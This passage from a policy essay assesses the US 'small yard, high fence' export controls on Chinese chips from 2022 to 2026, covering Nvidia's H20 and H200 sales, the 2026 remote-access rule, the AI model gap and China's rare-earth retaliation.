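Only the second reason depends on the technology itself. The other two depend on how much China can retaliate and how much allies and companies will accept, and both can change. If the United States found other sources of rare earths, for example, the risk of retaliation would be a weaker argument against a larger yard. Sullivan's reasons therefore support the size of the yard in the circumstances he faced, but they don't set a permanent limit.

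### Can the largest lead and the small yard fit together?

Commentators often conflate the two ideas under the name "Sullivan doctrine". Schneider applied the name to the September sentence about the largest possible lead, while Triolo uses it for the whole "small yard, high fence" framework. The introduction to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the doctrine as staying "several generations ahead", which is closer to the approach Sullivan said he was replacing.

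The ideas are consistent in principle. A government could seek the largest possible lead in advanced chips and leave every other technology alone, which would put one item in its yard with a very high fence around it. Triolo calls the combination "somewhat contradictory", partly because officials also described AI, biotechnology and green technology as national security concerns. That objection is weaker against the September speech, where Sullivan sought the largest lead only in "certain technologies".

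Geoffrey Gertz, a researcher at CNAS, made a broader criticism in The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024). He argued that the strategy's two goals, transforming the competition over technology and leaving the global economic order intact, were "inherently in conflict." "Inherently" is probably too strong, since a government can restrict a few products without disrupting most trade. But the conflict becomes harder to avoid as the controlled technology is used more widely across the economy, and foundational technologies are used more widely than most.

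Triolo's point about the word "advanced" is more damaging. He notes that the October 2022 limit for logic chips was already well behind what the leading manufacturers could produce when BIS set it. If the limit stays fixed while technology improves, more and more products end up above it. In the example with a ceiling at generation 8, the controls initially cover generations 9 and 10. Ten years later they cover generations 9 to 15. The number of controlled generations rises from two to seven, as does the lead, even though officials have not added a new kind of technology to the list. The yard can therefore cover a growing share of the products that companies sell even if the list of technologies stays short.

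The supply chain creates a second pressure to widen the controls. If they covered only the best AI chips, Chinese companies could still have substitutes made, so the October 2022 rule also covered foreign factories, chipmaking machines, their parts and engineers' know-how. Chinese developers might also rent the restricted chips through a cloud service, without any chip crossing the border, or buy them through customers in third countries. Each further control protects the lead in the same technology but affects more companies and more ordinary trade.

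Sullivan's focus on chokepoints suggests one limit, since Washington could restrict only the links in the supply chain that China cannot replace. But when China finds a substitute for one link, his question about substitutes is a reason to drop the control, while his aim of the largest possible lead is a reason to look for another link to restrict. He has not said which should take priority.

Whether a small yard is compatible with the largest possible lead depends on what "possible" means. If it means whatever is technically achievable, the largest lead will often require a bigger yard. If it means the largest lead the United States can keep without provoking severe retaliation or losing its allies, the two ideas are compatible, but the September phrase gives officials little guidance about where to stop. Sullivan's answers to ChinaTalk favour the second meaning. He said the administration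 chose to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment instead of using the foreign direct product rule to force them to comply. He conceded that China "got access to more manufacturing equipment" as a result, and said he was still not sure what the right answer was.

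## Did the yard stay small, and did the controls keep the lead?

Washington never published a list of what was in the yard, so the best guide to its size is the record of rule changes after October 2022.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS covered more chips, chipmaking machines and countries | Larger yard |
| September 2024 | BIS added quantum computers | Larger yard |
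| December 2024 | BIS added high-bandwidth memory, more machines and 140 organisations | Larger yard |
| January 2025 | Treasury limits on investment took effect; BIS added biotechnology equipment and issued the AI diffusion rule | Larger yard |
| April to July 2025 | BIS blocked Nvidia's H20 chip, then let sales resume | No lasting change |
| May 2025 | BIS said it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule | Smaller yard |
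| January 2026 | BIS began considering sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case | Lower fence |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted remote access to chips and added five countries | Larger yard |

### What Biden added

Besides repairing the test for links between chips, the October 2023 rule required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to more than 40 further countries, and to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever it operated. Without these requirements, Chinese buyers could have obtained the chips through subsidiaries or middlemen abroad. BIS also applied its equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

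The December 2024 package covered high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. BIS also added controls on 24 types of chipmaking machine and put 140 organisations, mostly Chinese, on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A new version of the foreign direct product rule covered machines made abroad, but BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, the most important foreign suppliers.

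Most of these steps applied to the supply chain for advanced chips, but some added separate technologies. BIS restricted quantum computers in September 2024 and, in January 2025, some laboratory machines that sort cells or analyse proteins. A Treasury rule barred certain American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and required investors to report others. All of these technologies belong to computing or biotechnology, two of the three families in Sullivan's speech. When Biden left office, the yard still covered a fairly small range of technologies, but it took in many more products, countries and companies than in 2022.

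The biggest expansion came a week before the end of Biden's term, when BIS announced the AI diffusion rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule would have created a tiered, worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of certain AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Eighteen close allies and partners could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would have faced caps. That is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's assurance in 2023 that the controls concerned a small number of countries. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The rule's fate supports Sullivan's argument that a small yard was easier to sustain politically.

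The reason for controlling chips also changed. In mid-2025 Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so much of this rethinking probably came after the first rule. The same chip matters to far more of the economy if it can train a general-purpose model than if it is used only to simulate weapons. A control can therefore have much wider effects than officials first intended, even if its text stays the same.

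### Trump's decisions on Nvidia's chips

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China with a processing score of about 2,400, half the licensing threshold. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the reversal contradicted the administration's own AI plan, which called for denying China high-end computing power.

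In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about the same processing score as the H100 (15,800). The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

This looked a lot like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. Within months, the best chip China could legally buy had moved up from the H20 to the H200. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200. By November 2026, Nvidia had a backlog of orders for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. China was therefore allowed chips two generations behind the newest American ones.

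Few of the H200s reached China, however. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under Trump, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The delay came largely from the Chinese side. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s in August, under import licences that it granted case by case. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

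Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China on 17 November, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The American government still allowed the sales, so Nvidia's decision was not the result of a new control.

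The new control, issued the same week, covers data centres. Since 2022 a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip had often been able to rent one abroad. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of combined processing score to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit equals roughly 760 H200 chips, at 15,800 points each. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. In the same rule, BIS tightened these narrower controls and formally removed most of the worldwide AI diffusion rule.

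Congress may go further. In early December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Washington was still allowing H200 sales to China case by case, according to Faisal. The measures were not yet law on 5 December.

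### The lead in chips

The October 2022 rule did not stop China from making chips more advanced than 14 nm. In August 2023 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. TSMC was then making 3 nm chips, so SMIC was about two generations behind, a smaller gap than the one between 14 nm and 5 nm that the AI commission described in 2021. Measured by the best chip each side could make, the lead did not grow in that period.

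Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A single Chinese company's H200 allowance was half that number. Some outside estimates of Huawei's output were much higher, though, and not all of its supply came from Chinese factories. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Huawei processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, for intermediaries that hid Huawei's role as the customer. Huawei's main AI chip uses two dies, so these could have gone into as many as a million chips.

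Sales of chipmaking equipment in China rose about 75 percent in two years, from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association. These figures include equipment for older chips and for foreign-owned factories, so they don't measure how much China spent on advanced production. Still, a very large trade in machines continued under the 2022 rule, and Sullivan acknowledged to ChinaTalk that Chinese companies had stockpiled some of them before further controls took effect.

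One of the most effective restrictions is older than Sullivan's policy. In 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machines to China. Without them, SMIC had to make 7 nm chips by printing fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and produces more defective chips. Some of the American lead in production therefore comes from this earlier restriction.

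James reported that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. This is weaker evidence of their quality than it seems, because American controls and Chinese import licences had both kept the main competitor out.

### The lead in AI models

The gap between models is smaller and harder to interpret. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

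Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls, because both compare open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Restricted access to chips cannot explain that gap, since Amazon can buy any chip it wants. Companies also differ in their data, their training methods and how long they wait before releasing a model, and American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

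Chinese developers also used the restricted chips. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States bars from China. An export lawyer suggested that some of this training had taken place in data centres abroad. A three-month gap may therefore show how much leaky controls achieved. It may equally have been the same without controls, since nobody can observe the models Chinese developers would have built with free access to chips.

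Model rankings do not measure how much AI the United States and China can each run, which can differ widely even when their best models are nearly equal. Each copy of a model needs chips to run on, so a chip shortage could limit China's use of AI. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, cited the researcher Lennart Heim's hope that the United States could field ten times as many AI workers as China.

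### Is it containment?

The Hinrich Foundation, an Asian organisation that studies trade, has called the policy containment under another name. Chinese officials make much the same charge. After the November 2026 rule, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing had also denounced the chip measures in the defence bill that July, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

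Labenz put the case to Sullivan in more detail. He said defenders of the controls had first wanted to deny China advanced military uses, then frontier AI models, and finally the economic benefit of running AI on a large scale. He compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor.

Sullivan answered that critics who called the controls dangerous also tended to call them useless, and that these claims were in tension. This is a weak reply, because a control can fail to stop China and still convince its leaders that the United States is hostile. His other points are better. He said that withholding the highest-end chips and machines was not the same as a full oil embargo, that China had export controls of its own, and that he had seen no sign that Beijing thought it had to go to war over chips. He also denied wanting to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients.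 But like BIS in 2022, he cited military-civil fusion to explain why the controls could not spare civilian buyers.

That last argument supports much of the critics' case, because it means a control aimed at the military also restricts hospitals. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, but it mainly tests where customers are headquartered and how much computing they rent, not whether the work is military. "Containment" is a fair description of American policy on the computing power behind frontier AI, but a poor one of policy towards the Chinese economy, since most trade continues.

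### Did the controls push China to build its own chips?

Sullivan answers this objection by saying that Beijing had already made making its own chips a priority, and the dates support him. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its *Made in China 2025* industrial plan the next year. In July 2022, three months before the American rule, analysts found a simple 7 nm chip from SMIC.

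The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which government priority alone does not do. Before the controls, Chinese technology companies could buy better chips from Nvidia and had little reason to accept the faults of local ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument for years, and said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

The H200 sales partly tested whether American restrictions were the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips. If they were, an offer of better chips should have weakened that drive. Instead Beijing refused most deliveries, and Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry. This supports Sullivan's view of what Beijing wanted in 2026, but it does not show what Beijing would have done without the controls, because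 by then China had spent more than three years learning that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. The controls probably sped up an effort that was already under way.

### Was the fence too low?

Many critics in Washington think the controls were too weak. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse the government of knowingly protecting loopholes. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such gaps "for years".

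The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that American authorities suspected the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The controls on shipments did not apply to renting Chinese customers remote access to chips.

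On The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan supported selling chips to Gulf states only in limited numbers and under strict security standards, to prevent diversion to China. But he is sceptical that one more measure would have been decisive. When asked on ChinaTalk whether harsher action against Huawei would have worked, he compared the argument to the claim that "real socialism has never been tried", though he allowed that the argument might be right.

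Sullivan is least certain about equipment. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in 2023, months after the American rule, and Chinese factories kept buying in the meantime. Sullivan had doubts about not using the foreign direct product rule from the start, but he still preferred negotiation. He told ChinaTalk that allies that Washington coerces will comply today but try to depend less on the United States over time, though he admitted that he could not prove this.

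The drawbacks of his choice are easier to see than the benefits. Chinese factories bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, while the goodwill he hoped to preserve can't be measured in dollars. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also want Washington to rally its partners, so not every critic who wants stricter controls wants to force them on allies. Some senators do, and Tang described a proposal to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

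### Did restraint avoid retaliation over rare earths?

Sullivan told ChinaTalk that his team kept the yard small "precisely to avoid the massive counterreaction" that followed Trump's 145 percent tariffs. China did retaliate under Biden, however, and it used minerals to do so:

- In July 2023 it announced licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.
- On 20 October 2023, three days after BIS announced its new chip rule, it announced licences for graphite, a battery material.
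- In August 2024 it did the same for antimony, which is used in ammunition and batteries.
- On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced its large package, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The timing of the graphite licences and the December ban makes it hard to say that restraint avoided retaliation, though restraint may have limited its scale. Ganglani (2026) writes in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the licensing of rare earths in April 2025 disrupted supplies enough to threaten factory production in the United States and Europe. None of the earlier measures had an effect that large.

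The 145 percent tariff rate cannot have triggered the rare-earth licences, though. China announced them on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced a further 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The total reached 145 percent only on 9 April, after several rounds of escalation. Sullivan is right that a broad trade attack came first, but it was smaller than he describes.

A later episode fits his theory better because it involved export controls. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, which added thousands of businesses at once. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures in the truce that followed. The sudden, large expansion of the yard did bring a severe response, but the size of the yard was not the only thing that had changed since 2022. By then China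 had a working licensing system and had seen in April how well it worked.

Sullivan accepts some blame for leaving the United States exposed. He said the Biden administration knew about the weakness and invested in other suppliers, but that China drove down prices and put at least one processing plant at risk of closure. He concluded that the administration had shown "not enough alacrity". The threat has since influenced American decisions on chips. Tang reported that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. When the remote-access rule appeared, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

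China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with that rule, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were friendly in public but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Their truce runs until 10 January 2027.
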